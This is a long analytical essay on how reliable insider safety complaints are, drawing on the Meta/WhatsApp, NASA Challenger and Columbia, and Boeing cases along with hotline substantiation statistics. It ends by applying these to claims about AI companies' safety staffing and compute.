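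Baig is unlikely to have miscounted WhatsApp's 10 security engineers, but his comparison with 200 at other companies is weaker. CyberScoop's account doesn't name those companies, and WhatsApp could also draw on its parent company's central security team, which Baig mentions in his complaint. If 100 of that team's engineers had spent half their time on WhatsApp, the service would have had the equivalent of 60 security engineers rather than 10, which is still far below 200.

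Meta answered mostly by attacking Baig's performance and status. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the suit "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor work makes distorted claims. Baig described himself as head of security, but another spokesman said he had never held that role and was a software engineering manager with more senior security staff above him. If so, he may have seen less of Meta's security work than the title he claimed would suggest. But neither man said how many security engineers WhatsApp had in the replies that CyberScoop printed.

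Baig says his supervisor first called his work poor three days after he raised his concerns, having praised him three months earlier. That timing would support his retaliation claim. Meta could reply that a manager may honestly change his mind about an employee, and the reviews from before and after would help show which account is right.

OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, handles such complaints and rejected Baig's in February 2025. It found that he "did not make a prima facie showing", meaning that his allegations weren't enough on their face to support a case. It also thought that Meta's repeated concerns about his performance, recorded in documents he had supplied, broke the causal link between his reports and his dismissal. Meta told CyberScoop that the investigation had cleared it of wrongdoing in the firing. That fairly describes the result on retaliation, but the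 letters CyberScoop quotes don't assess whether WhatsApp had enough security engineers.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he hadn't adequately alleged that he reported fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The law he was using protects reports of certain kinds of fraud and securities violations, so complaining to an employer about weak security or a small security team wasn't enough by itself.

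In September a judge let part of Baig's revised complaint proceed because he had plausibly alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then asked for a permanent dismissal, arguing that he still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about those reports, and lost on 27 November. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, reports that the judge found it plausible that Meta and three executives knew of the reports or suspected them.

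"Plausible" is a low standard. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so no court has yet tested Baig's figure of 10 engineers.

The standard can still exclude some claims, as another WhatsApp case shows. In July 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a class action alleging that Meta staff could read users' messages. The plaintiffs relied on anonymous whistleblowers. National Law Review's *Anonymous and Unsubstantiated* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs didn't have to name the whistleblowers but did have to give some basis for thinking they knew what they were describing. Baig's complaint provides that basis for the staffing claim by giving his job, the months in which he raised the claim and the people he told.

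If his case continues, his lawyers can ask for the presentation he gave in 2022 and for that year's organisation charts. The presentation would show whether he was already complaining of having only 10 engineers before Meta had any reason to dismiss him. The charts would show whether there were 10, and how many people in Meta's central team also worked on WhatsApp.

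## Boeing's quality inspectors and NASA's safety staff

Insiders at NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol and at Boeing complained of little support and rushed work. Official investigators checked these complaints by reading the files, questioning the managers and examining the hardware, whereas Baig's claim about WhatsApp is still untested.

The investigators' reports help to separate three questions that people tend to merge when arguing about safety resources: whether the organisation cut resources, whether the cut made its safety work worse, and whether the worse safety work caused an accident. An insider who is right about the cut can still be wrong that it led to an accident.

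### The memos from Thiokol

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Thiokol built the rocket motors in segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber O-rings, which gas had damaged on many earlier flights.

Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly asked R. K. Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, for a team to fix the seals (*Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*, 1985). Without one, he wrote, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Lund announced a task force on 20 August, so Boisjoly nominally got his team within three weeks.

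By October the team's members were complaining that they couldn't get anything done. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed after the accident, quotes two of them in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Bob Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began his report of 1 October with "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force, that colleagues in manufacturing and quality wanted to help but had other important work, and that people in other departments were resisting. Three days later Boisjoly complained that managers weren't supporting the team. He added that NASA was sending an engineer to stay with the team, which he attributed to Thiokol's slow response.

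Boisjoly knew how to press a case, and in an earlier memo he had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. But other people supported his complaint. S. R. Stein, a project engineer at Thiokol, also wrote that the task force wasn't getting full support. J. E. Kingsbury, a director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, told a colleague that the work didn't seem to have the priority he gave it. Brian Russell, another member of the team, testified that Thiokol had assigned full-time people to it. That may be true, but the team could still have had too few of them.

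The commission concluded that neither Thiokol nor NASA had responded adequately to internal warnings or tried in time to develop a new seal. It didn't determine how many engineers the task force needed, so it confirmed the complaint about support more clearly than any complaint about staff numbers.

Ten more engineers probably would not have saved Challenger. By the end of August, five months before the launch, Thiokol already had 43 ideas for redesigning the type of joint that later failed, and one of its supervisors thought some of the long-term solutions would take several years. Grounding the shuttle would have worked. Ebeling told other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem, but he later told the commission that he had not voiced this concern "to the right people."

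Boisjoly is famous because events proved him right, so his case isn't evidence of how often such warnings are correct. It is an example of a well-documented warning, though. He and Ebeling wrote to their own managers, with dates and details, months before the accident, so they could not have been trying to blame anyone for it.

### The safety staff nobody mentioned

NASA had its own staff for safety, reliability and quality assurance, who should have noticed the damaged seals. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff, and it called its chapter about them "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold.

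The chapter contains few staffing figures, and the most striking one is easy to misuse because it covers only one office at headquarters. NASA's Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for this work and a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on reliability and quality assurance for the shuttle and another spent 10%, together about a third of a full-time job. The Johnson Space Center in Houston had many engineers on similar work, though they lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware.

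Four years later, a Senate Commerce Committee hearing produced larger figures, recorded in *Hubble Space Telescope and the Space Shuttle Problems* (1990). Senator Al Gore, citing NASA's figures, said that the agency had cut its quality assurance staff by 70% between 1970 and 1985, and by 87% at Marshall. Some decline is unsurprising, since NASA was still flying to the Moon in 1970, but its total civil service workforce shrank by only about a third over the same period. On these figures, the share of staff who worked on quality assurance fell by more than half.

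The cuts therefore happened, and the commission found that Marshall's safety workforce was shrinking while the shuttle was flying more often. NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982 and apparently thought routine flights would need less checking.

The commission also found that the reductions had "seriously limited capability" in safety work. Its best example of poor safety work is a trend that nobody noticed. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one case of O-ring damage or leakage in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the 25th, which was Challenger's last, more than half had some. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said the data "just jumps off the page at you" when assembled properly, which his people had not done.

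A shortage of staff doesn't explain this example very well, because one person could have compared 25 flights in a day or two, though perhaps nobody had the time. Bunn also reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware, and a bigger department with the same boss might have been just as quiet. Another failure had no obvious connection with headcount. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and Marshall sent them none of its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985.

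The commission said only that a properly functioning safety programme "might" have prevented the accident. It said the people who decided to launch did so because they didn't know about the recent trouble with the seals or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that NASA's safety programmes were "grossly inadequate", but it thought the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions. It said that managers at every level had received information about the seals, and that headquarters had received at least one detailed briefing. If the committee is right, more safety staff might have changed little, because they would have been repeating what managers had already heard. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that the commission's account of bad communication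 has dominated later writing about the accident.

The committee also worried that years of staff cuts had left NASA short of technical expertise, but decided it didn't have enough evidence for a formal finding. It did find that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that Congress and the committee itself had helped to create that schedule pressure. The last point deserves extra weight because the committee's members were criticising themselves.

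### Columbia and the second round of cuts

After the Challenger disaster, the commission recommended a safety office with enough staff, direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office and appointed George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that NASA also work out how many government staff it needed to check the manufacture of rocket motors, so NASA presumably had no good estimate before then.

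In the 1990s NASA cut the shuttle workforce again, and insiders objected. GAO reported in *Space Shuttle* that the programme's needs exceeded its expected budgets for 1996 to 2000 by at least 10%, and that its managers doubted they could find all the savings. Jeremiah Pearson, who had run human spaceflight at NASA, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the agency's head, Daniel Goldin, and other managers had overruled him when he argued against cutting the workforce so fast. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, devoted one chapter of a report to downsizing and another to the independence of safety oversight.

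On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch a piece of foam insulation had fallen from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the number of people working on the shuttle had fallen 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Pearson was therefore right that the cuts were deep, though the board didn't say what pace would have been safe.

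The board's findings on independence were worse than its figures on staffing. NASA's central safety office had come to set policy and give advice, without the direct authority the Rogers Commission had wanted. Most of the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They attended the meetings about the foam strike, but the board found that they accepted the analysis without questioning it. A headcount at those meetings would have wrongly suggested that NASA had fixed the problem of 1986.

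The Columbia board listed "years of resource constraints" among the organisational causes of the accident, along with schedule pressure and the false belief that the shuttle was a mature vehicle. This is a firmer claim about cause than the one about Challenger, but it doesn't establish how large the effect was. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, and managers did not pursue the requests. A larger workforce might have included someone who pushed harder for the pictures, but managers might still have refused.

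### Three insiders at Boeing

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing assembles the 787 Dreamliner. He retired in 2017 after more than 30 years with the company. He said that managers cared more about speed than quality and pressed staff not to document defects. He also made several claims about parts that an inspector could physically check.

One claim was that the factory had lost track of defective parts and that hurried workers had taken some from scrap bins and fitted them to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft manufacturers, reviewed the factory in 2017, found that at least 53 defective parts were missing, and ordered Boeing to correct the problem. Boeing said it had. The FAA didn't establish that any of the missing parts had ended up in an aircraft.

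Barnett also said that sharp metal slivers were falling onto wiring for the flight controls. The FAA told Boeing to remove the slivers before delivering any more Dreamliners. Boeing said it was complying but denied that the slivers made the aircraft unsafe. Barnett said that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen systems had failed in a test. Boeing admitted finding some oxygen bottles that didn't work properly but said none had gone into aircraft. The FAA couldn't substantiate his complaint that the company had ignored the fault, because Boeing told it that work was under way.

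OSHA dismissed Barnett's retaliation complaint against Boeing, as it later did Baig's against Meta. Barnett appealed, but died in March 2024 before lawyers had finished questioning him for the case. Police concluded that he had killed himself.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that builds the 737, complained about staffing and pace. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend temporarily shutting down the production line. He wrote that workers were exhausted and that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing plane. He later told the House Transportation Committee that the factory had been short of mechanics, electricians and technicians, and that overtime had more than doubled. Within nine months of his email, two new 737 MAX aircraft from the factory crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died.

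Boeing answered that it had taken his concerns seriously but that he hadn't identified any particular defect. It called his suggestion of a link with the crashes "completely unfounded". Boeing's own delivery figures support his account of the disruption. It delivered only 29 of its 737s in July 2018, when it was aiming to build 52 a month. The House committee obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and its final report in 2020 also found that commercial pressure on the 737 MAX had compromised safety. But most of its evidence was about the aircraft's design and approval rather than conditions in the factory.

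Whether factory conditions helped cause the crashes is still in dispute. Both aircraft had software that pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor. In the Indonesian crash, the sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had set up wrongly. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure in the other crash on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, as Pierson had suspected. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected that explanation and thought something, most likely a bird, had knocked part of the sensor off.

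Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, said publicly in April 2024 that workers on the Dreamliner were failing to fill tiny gaps between fuselage sections because managers wanted to clear bottlenecks. He said the aircraft could wear out early as a result. He told a Senate subcommittee that Boeing's data showed workers had failed to deal properly with gaps beyond the permitted size 98.7% of the time.

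Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the aircraft's structure inaccurate. It said it had put a test fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights, far more than a Dreamliner makes in its working life, and had found no fatigue. This is a good answer to his prediction, though an outsider would want to know whether the gaps in the test fuselage were as large as those he described. Some aircraft certainly had gaps. Boeing had found the problem itself and stopped delivering Dreamliners for most of the time between late 2020 and August 2022. The FAA said it was investigating his claims, but it has apparently never published a finding that the gaps make aircraft in service unsafe.

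### The missing bolts

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB recovered the panel and found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the plane took off. Workers had opened the panel at the factory to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back.

Stan Deal, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told staff ten days later that Boeing had increased its number of quality inspectors by 20% since 2019. But starting from 2019 may make the increase look better than it was, because early that year the machinists' union was protesting against a plan to cut about 900 inspectors' jobs over two years. A hypothetical company that cut its inspectors from 3,000 to 2,500 and then hired 20% more would be back where it started. Boeing didn't publish the figures needed to tell whether something similar had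 happened there.

The NTSB's final report, in 2025, found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, so they couldn't reliably follow its process for removing parts. It did not blame a shortage of inspectors. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever opened a panel like this, and he was on holiday. As in the meetings about Columbia's foam, counting the staff would not have revealed the problem. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for ineffective oversight of the factory.

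In late February 2024 an expert panel reported to the FAA on Boeing's safety culture, in a review Congress had required after the two crashes. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between what senior managers and other employees believed about safety, and said managers could still retaliate against employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. These findings support the three men's general picture of the company but don't confirm their specific claims, because the panel's job was not to investigate particular aircraft or incidents.

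Better evidence of production pressure came in September 2025, when the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging hundreds of breaches of quality rules. In one case, the agency said, an employee had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

| Insider | Allegation | What investigators or the company established | Status |
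|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | A failed seal could destroy a shuttle | A failed seal destroyed Challenger | Confirmed |
| Boisjoly and Ebeling | The seal team lacked people and support | Thiokol and NASA responded inadequately, but nobody established how many people the team needed | Partly confirmed |
| Pearson | NASA was cutting the shuttle workforce too fast | The workforce fell by 42%, and tight resources contributed to the loss of Columbia | Partly confirmed |
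| Barnett | Boeing lost track of defective parts | At least 53 were missing | Confirmed |
| Barnett | Workers fitted scrapped parts to aircraft | No public finding | Unconfirmed |
| Barnett | Metal slivers endangered wiring | The slivers were there, but Boeing denies the danger | Partly confirmed |
| Barnett | A quarter of oxygen systems failed a test, and Boeing ignored it | Some bottles were faulty, but the FAA could not substantiate inaction | Partly confirmed |
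| Pierson | The 737 factory was short of workers and under too much pressure | Production fell behind, and Congress found commercial pressure on the programme | Partly confirmed |
| Pierson | Factory conditions contributed to the crashes | Ethiopian investigators agreed about one crash and the NTSB disagreed | Unconfirmed |
| Pierson | Boeing was hiding its records of the work on the exit panel | The NTSB found that nobody had made the required record of the panel's removal | Rejected for that record |
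| Salehpour | Fuselage gaps exceeded the limit | Boeing had found such gaps and stopped deliveries, but nobody has publicly confirmed his 98.7% | Partly confirmed |
| Salehpour | The gaps could make aircraft fail early | No public finding, and Boeing cites tests that found no fatigue | Unconfirmed |

Investigators fully confirmed two allegations, both about physical objects (a seal and a set of missing parts). Most of the allegations they partly confirmed describe a real condition, but nobody could establish its consequences. Pierson was well placed to see tired workers and unfinished aircraft in 2018, and the evidence supports what he said about both. He had retired long before the panel blew off, and the evidence for his claim about hidden records is weaker.

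The next table gives the best-supported answers to the three questions for each accident.

| Accident | Were resources cut? | Did this impair safety work? | Did that cause the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes | Yes, according to the commission, along with poor independence and reporting | Possibly |
| Columbia | Yes | Probably, but dependence on the programme's money did too | It contributed, according to the board |
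| The 737 MAX crashes | The factory was overstretched, which is not the same as a cut | Not established | Disputed for one crash, and no finding for the other |
| The exit panel | Boeing planned to cut inspectors, but the net change is unclear | Training and oversight were inadequate, but nobody traced this to a cut | Poor training and oversight did, but not a proven cut |

### What made checking possible

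The investigators could check these claims largely because something had broken. Salvage crews recovered the burnt section of Challenger's booster from the Atlantic. The Columbia board had a piece of foam fired at a section of wing, and the foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA's engineers had doubted that foam could do so much damage, and the test settled the question better than interviews could have. No Dreamliner has broken up in the way Salehpour feared, and his central claim is still unresolved.

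The records that NASA's rules required mattered nearly as much. Managers had to hold a formal review before each flight, so the Rogers Commission could read what they had said about the seals each time. Within days of the accident, a spokeswoman for one shuttle contractor told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that NASA had impounded the company's records. That made them harder to alter, but it also left them in the hands of an agency under investigation.

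Investigators also need the power to make people answer. The commission heard witnesses under oath and sent teams to Alabama and Utah to question those involved in the argument over the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Trying to Reconstruct Launching Dispute*. Marshall's managers kept defending their procedures afterwards, but they had to do so while answering questions about particular documents. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but two months after the panel blew off, its chair told Congress that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the workers on the door team. Boeing provided them soon after she complained, but by then it had recorded over the factory's security video.

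The FAA could enter Boeing's factories long before anyone filed a lawsuit, which allowed it to look for Barnett's missing parts. But such access helps only if the regulator uses it, and Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, admitted to Congress in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

| What helped investigators | AI companies in December 2026 |
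|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Rarely any; computer logs are the nearest equivalent, and the company usually holds them |
| Records that rules require | Some, on risk assessments and serious incidents, but apparently none on how much staff or compute safety work receives |
| Power to compel answers | Yes, through courts, Congress and state attorneys general |
| A regulator with access | Partly in the EU, which can demand documents and evaluate models; in the United States, mostly outside assessors whom the companies have let in |

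AI companies are most exposed to subpoenas. But a subpoena produces only what someone asks for, and California's attorney general and Musk's lawyers were both pursuing something other than OpenAI's safety budgets.

AI companies have no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates every serious airline accident in the United States whether or not the manufacturer wants it to. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't create state inspectors who can visit a company and read its logs. The EU has stronger powers over the models themselves. It could also ask a company for documents about the staff and compute behind its safety work, especially if the company has signed the code of practice, in which signatories promise appropriate resources.

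The missing paperwork for the exit panel shows most clearly what such rules add. Boeing's own process, which the FAA expected it to follow, required a record whenever workers removed a part like that. When the NTSB asked for the record and there wasn't one, its absence was evidence that the process had failed. An AI company that keeps no record of how many chips its safety team used last quarter has apparently broken no rule, so investigators could learn much less from a missing record.

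## How often insiders' reports are confirmed

Engineers have presumably written many memos that were as urgent as Roger Boisjoly's but concerned parts that never failed, and hardly anyone remembers them. Suppose 200 engineers warn of disasters and 20 are right. If the public remembers only five of those 20, anyone who judges by those five will think such warnings are always right, when only 10% were.

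A better guide would be the share of all reports that prove correct, including the forgotten ones. Nobody has calculated that share for AI companies, but figures exist for other employers.

### Company hotlines

Many large employers let staff report misconduct through a hotline or website, and then investigate the reports themselves. NAVEX sells such systems and publishes what it calls the largest dataset of its kind. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation confirmed 44% of allegations. NAVEX has a commercial interest in making hotlines look useful, but its customers decide which reports to confirm.

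A tenth of the customer organisations confirmed 8% or less of the allegations they decided, while another tenth confirmed 83% or more. Employees' honesty is unlikely to vary that much between workplaces. Some organisations probably investigate more thoroughly or require less proof than others.

The rate also depends on the subject. These figures pool the reports from all the organisations:

| Subject of the report | Share confirmed in 2025 |
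|---|---|
| Immediate threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Workplace health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

An investigator can inspect a broken guard rail, but to confirm retaliation she has to establish a manager's motive. Even pooled rates can be unstable, since the accounting rate was 61% a year earlier.

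Organisations confirmed a median of 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, and they are harder to question. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up on their report. They also tend to report different things. Only 7% of reports about immediate threats were anonymous, compared with 40% of those about discrimination, which is much harder to prove. NAVEX doesn't compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the reporters themselves.

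### Why "not substantiated" differs from "false"

NAVEX counts a report as unsubstantiated if an investigation shows it to be inaccurate. It puts cases with insufficient information in a separate category and leaves them out of the substantiation rate. If an organisation confirms 44 allegations, rejects 56 and closes another 50 for lack of information, its rate is 44%, although it confirmed only 29% of the 150 allegations it received.

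In practice, an investigator who finds no proof either way may still mark a report as unsubstantiated. Imagine 100 reports, of which 60 are true. The investigators manage to confirm 70% of the true ones and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones:

confirmed: 60 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.05 = 44

The substantiation rate is 44%, but 60 of the 100 reports are true, including 18 of the 56 that the investigators did not confirm. If the reports were anonymous and the investigators could confirm only 53% of the true ones, the rate would drop to 34%, the same as NAVEX's median for anonymous reports, even though the reporters were just as accurate.

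### Secondhand reports and managers' verdicts

For a more detailed study of the same kind of data, NAVEX gave the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch access to more than two million reports to over 1,000 listed American companies from 2004 to 2017. They wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), a later summary in Harvard Business Review, says managers were nearly twice as likely to do so, perhaps because the researchers adjusted the two figures differently.

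Stubben and Welch suggest that people often file petty reports about wrongs done to themselves, such as a moved stapler, but rarely do so on a colleague's behalf. Witnesses who took part in the misconduct may also be afraid to report it, so someone who only heard about it reports it instead.

In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues followed up the result with experiments on how managers judge credibility. According to the Harvard Business Review summary, managers thought that people who passed on secondhand information wanted to help and had already checked it. A substantiation rate therefore partly reflects what managers find believable, and they could be wrong, so the result doesn't mean that hearsay is more accurate than direct observation.

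Lawsuits provide a check that depends less on managers' opinions. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), an earlier post by Stubben and Welch, compared how actively companies used their reporting systems, measured partly by the number of reports. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of spread, went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. This would be surprising if most reports were worthless. But companies that encourage reports may also be better run in other ways, which would reduce lawsuits even if the reports did nothing.

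The number of complaints therefore doesn't show whether a company is unusually bad. According to Internal Auditor, Stubben and Welch found that fast-growing companies and those with weaker governance use their internal reporting systems less. The leading AI companies are growing very fast, so one could have few internal safety complaints because its staff don't use the system.

### Studies of fraud and enforcement

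In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied a sample of alleged frauds rather than a sample of insiders' reports. The sample covered 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed it. Employees had exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

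The 17% is the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed, about 37 cases. It doesn't measure how often employees' accusations are true, because employees might have made 50 false accusations or 5,000 without changing it. The sample also excludes lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which removes many unsuccessful accusations. Nearly all the remaining companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so their frauds are, strictly speaking, only alleged.

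Dyck and colleagues also found that the best-known insider was not always the first to expose a fraud. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because the scandal was already coming out when she contributed.

Evidence from Dyck and colleagues on retaliation and rewards helps explain why many accurate reports never appear. Of the named employees who revealed fraud, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that the rewards had led to too many frivolous suits. Nobody offers a comparable reward for revealing that an AI company has given a safety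 team too few chips.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Andrew Call, Martin and colleagues found that enforcement actions involving whistleblowers tended to begin sooner and bring higher penalties and longer prison sentences for executives. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, an earlier version covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of them had at least one whistleblower complaint. The researchers estimated that whistleblowers had added about $21 billion to total penalties of $70 billion.

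This is good evidence that whistleblowers help regulators, though whistleblowers may also be more likely to report serious frauds. It can't show how often they are right, because the sample includes only companies that had already faced enforcement and so leaves out complaints that regulators investigated without finding anything.

### Official complaints

The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. That is about 0.2% of the number of tips, or 0.4% without those two people's, but neither figure measures how many tips were accurate. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, often years later. True reports of small violations, or of things the SEC doesn't regulate, earn nothing.

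OSHA formally upholds only a few per cent of the retaliation complaints it closes, while many more end in a settlement. It decides whether an employer punished someone for reporting a problem, so the report itself can be true or false whichever way OSHA rules. For example, OSHA dismissed John Barnett's complaint against Boeing, although the FAA had confirmed his report that defective parts were missing from the factory. An employee can also win a complaint when the report was an honest mistake.

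| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 44% in NAVEX's data | Allegations that a typical employer confirmed or rejected | Whether the employer was right |
| 17% in the study by Dyck and colleagues | Alleged frauds that came to light | How many employee accusations were false |
| 145 of 1,133 companies in the study by Call and colleagues | Companies facing enforcement | How many complaints led nowhere |
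| 0.2% at the SEC | Awards compared with tips in one year | Whether the other tips were true |
| A few per cent at OSHA | Retaliation complaints it closed | Whether the original report was true |

Only the figure from NAVEX comes close to answering how often insiders are right.

### Applying the rates to AI safety resources

Hotline investigators usually have a rule to apply. They can compare a blocked fire exit with the fire code, but no code specifies how many researchers or chips an AI safety team needs. An investigator could confirm that managers refused most of a team's requests for compute, but would have no standard for deciding whether the team was "starved". None of NAVEX's 24 categories is for understaffed departments.

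Specific claims about AI companies, such as claims about dates, headcounts and refused requests, most resemble the health and safety reports in NAVEX's data, because someone could check them against a record. Claims that executives don't care about safety are more like retaliation complaints, since they depend on motives. The comparison is rough because the health and safety reports are mostly about physical conditions at work, which employers probably find easier to admit than a broken public promise.

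Few insiders' claims about safety resources at AI companies are investigated. An OpenAI representative confirmed that testers had compressed GPT-4o's evaluations into a week, but no independent investigator appears to have ruled on a disputed claim about an AI company's safety staff or compute. That leaves almost no cases from which to calculate how often such claims are confirmed.

Even with more cases, the confirmation rate would depend on the counting rule. The table in Section 11 lists 12 allegations by insiders at NASA, its contractor and Boeing. Two were fully confirmed, six partly confirmed, three unconfirmed and one rejected. The rate is 17% if only full confirmations count and 67% if partial ones count too. NAVEX's method also leaves out undecided cases, here the three unconfirmed allegations, which gives 89%. All 12 allegations came from well-known insiders, so none of these percentages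 is a fair estimate for insiders in general.

### Choosing a starting probability

Suppose a named member of an AI safety team says that managers refused most of the team's requests for chips last year. A reporter then obtains an email in which a manager seems to acknowledge the refusals. A reader guesses that such an email is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. The table shows the updated probability of the claim for several starting probabilities, using a ratio of 4 for this email and 20 for a much more explicit one.

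| Starting probability | Where it comes from | After a ratio of 4 | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Retaliation reports | 43% | 79% |
| 34% | Anonymous reports | 67% | 91% |
| 44% | All reports | 76% | 94% |
| 50% | Named reports | 80% | 95% |
| 64% | Health and safety reports | 88% | 97% |

With the weaker email, the choice of starting probability changes the final probability by 45 percentage points, enough to decide whether the reader believes the claim. With the stronger email, the difference is 18 points. The starting probability is therefore most worth arguing about when the other evidence is weak, as it usually is with AI companies.

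Readers can easily count the insider's statement twice when they use NAVEX's rates. Section 1's example started with a 25% chance, before anyone had spoken, and then applied a ratio of 6 for the former employee's statement. NAVEX's rates cover only reports that were made, so they already account for someone coming forward. A reader who started at 44% and then applied the ratio of 6 would end up above 80% without any new evidence. A reader who starts with the 50% rate for named reports also shouldn't raise it because the insider gave her name.

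For a specific claim by a named insider who saw the relevant decisions, 50% is a defensible starting point, but employers differ too much for it to be precise. It is safer to try 35% and 65% as well. With the weaker email, those give 68% and 88%, so a reader can reasonably think managers probably refused the requests, even without choosing one starting rate. None of these rates is suitable for the claim that a company neglects safety in general.
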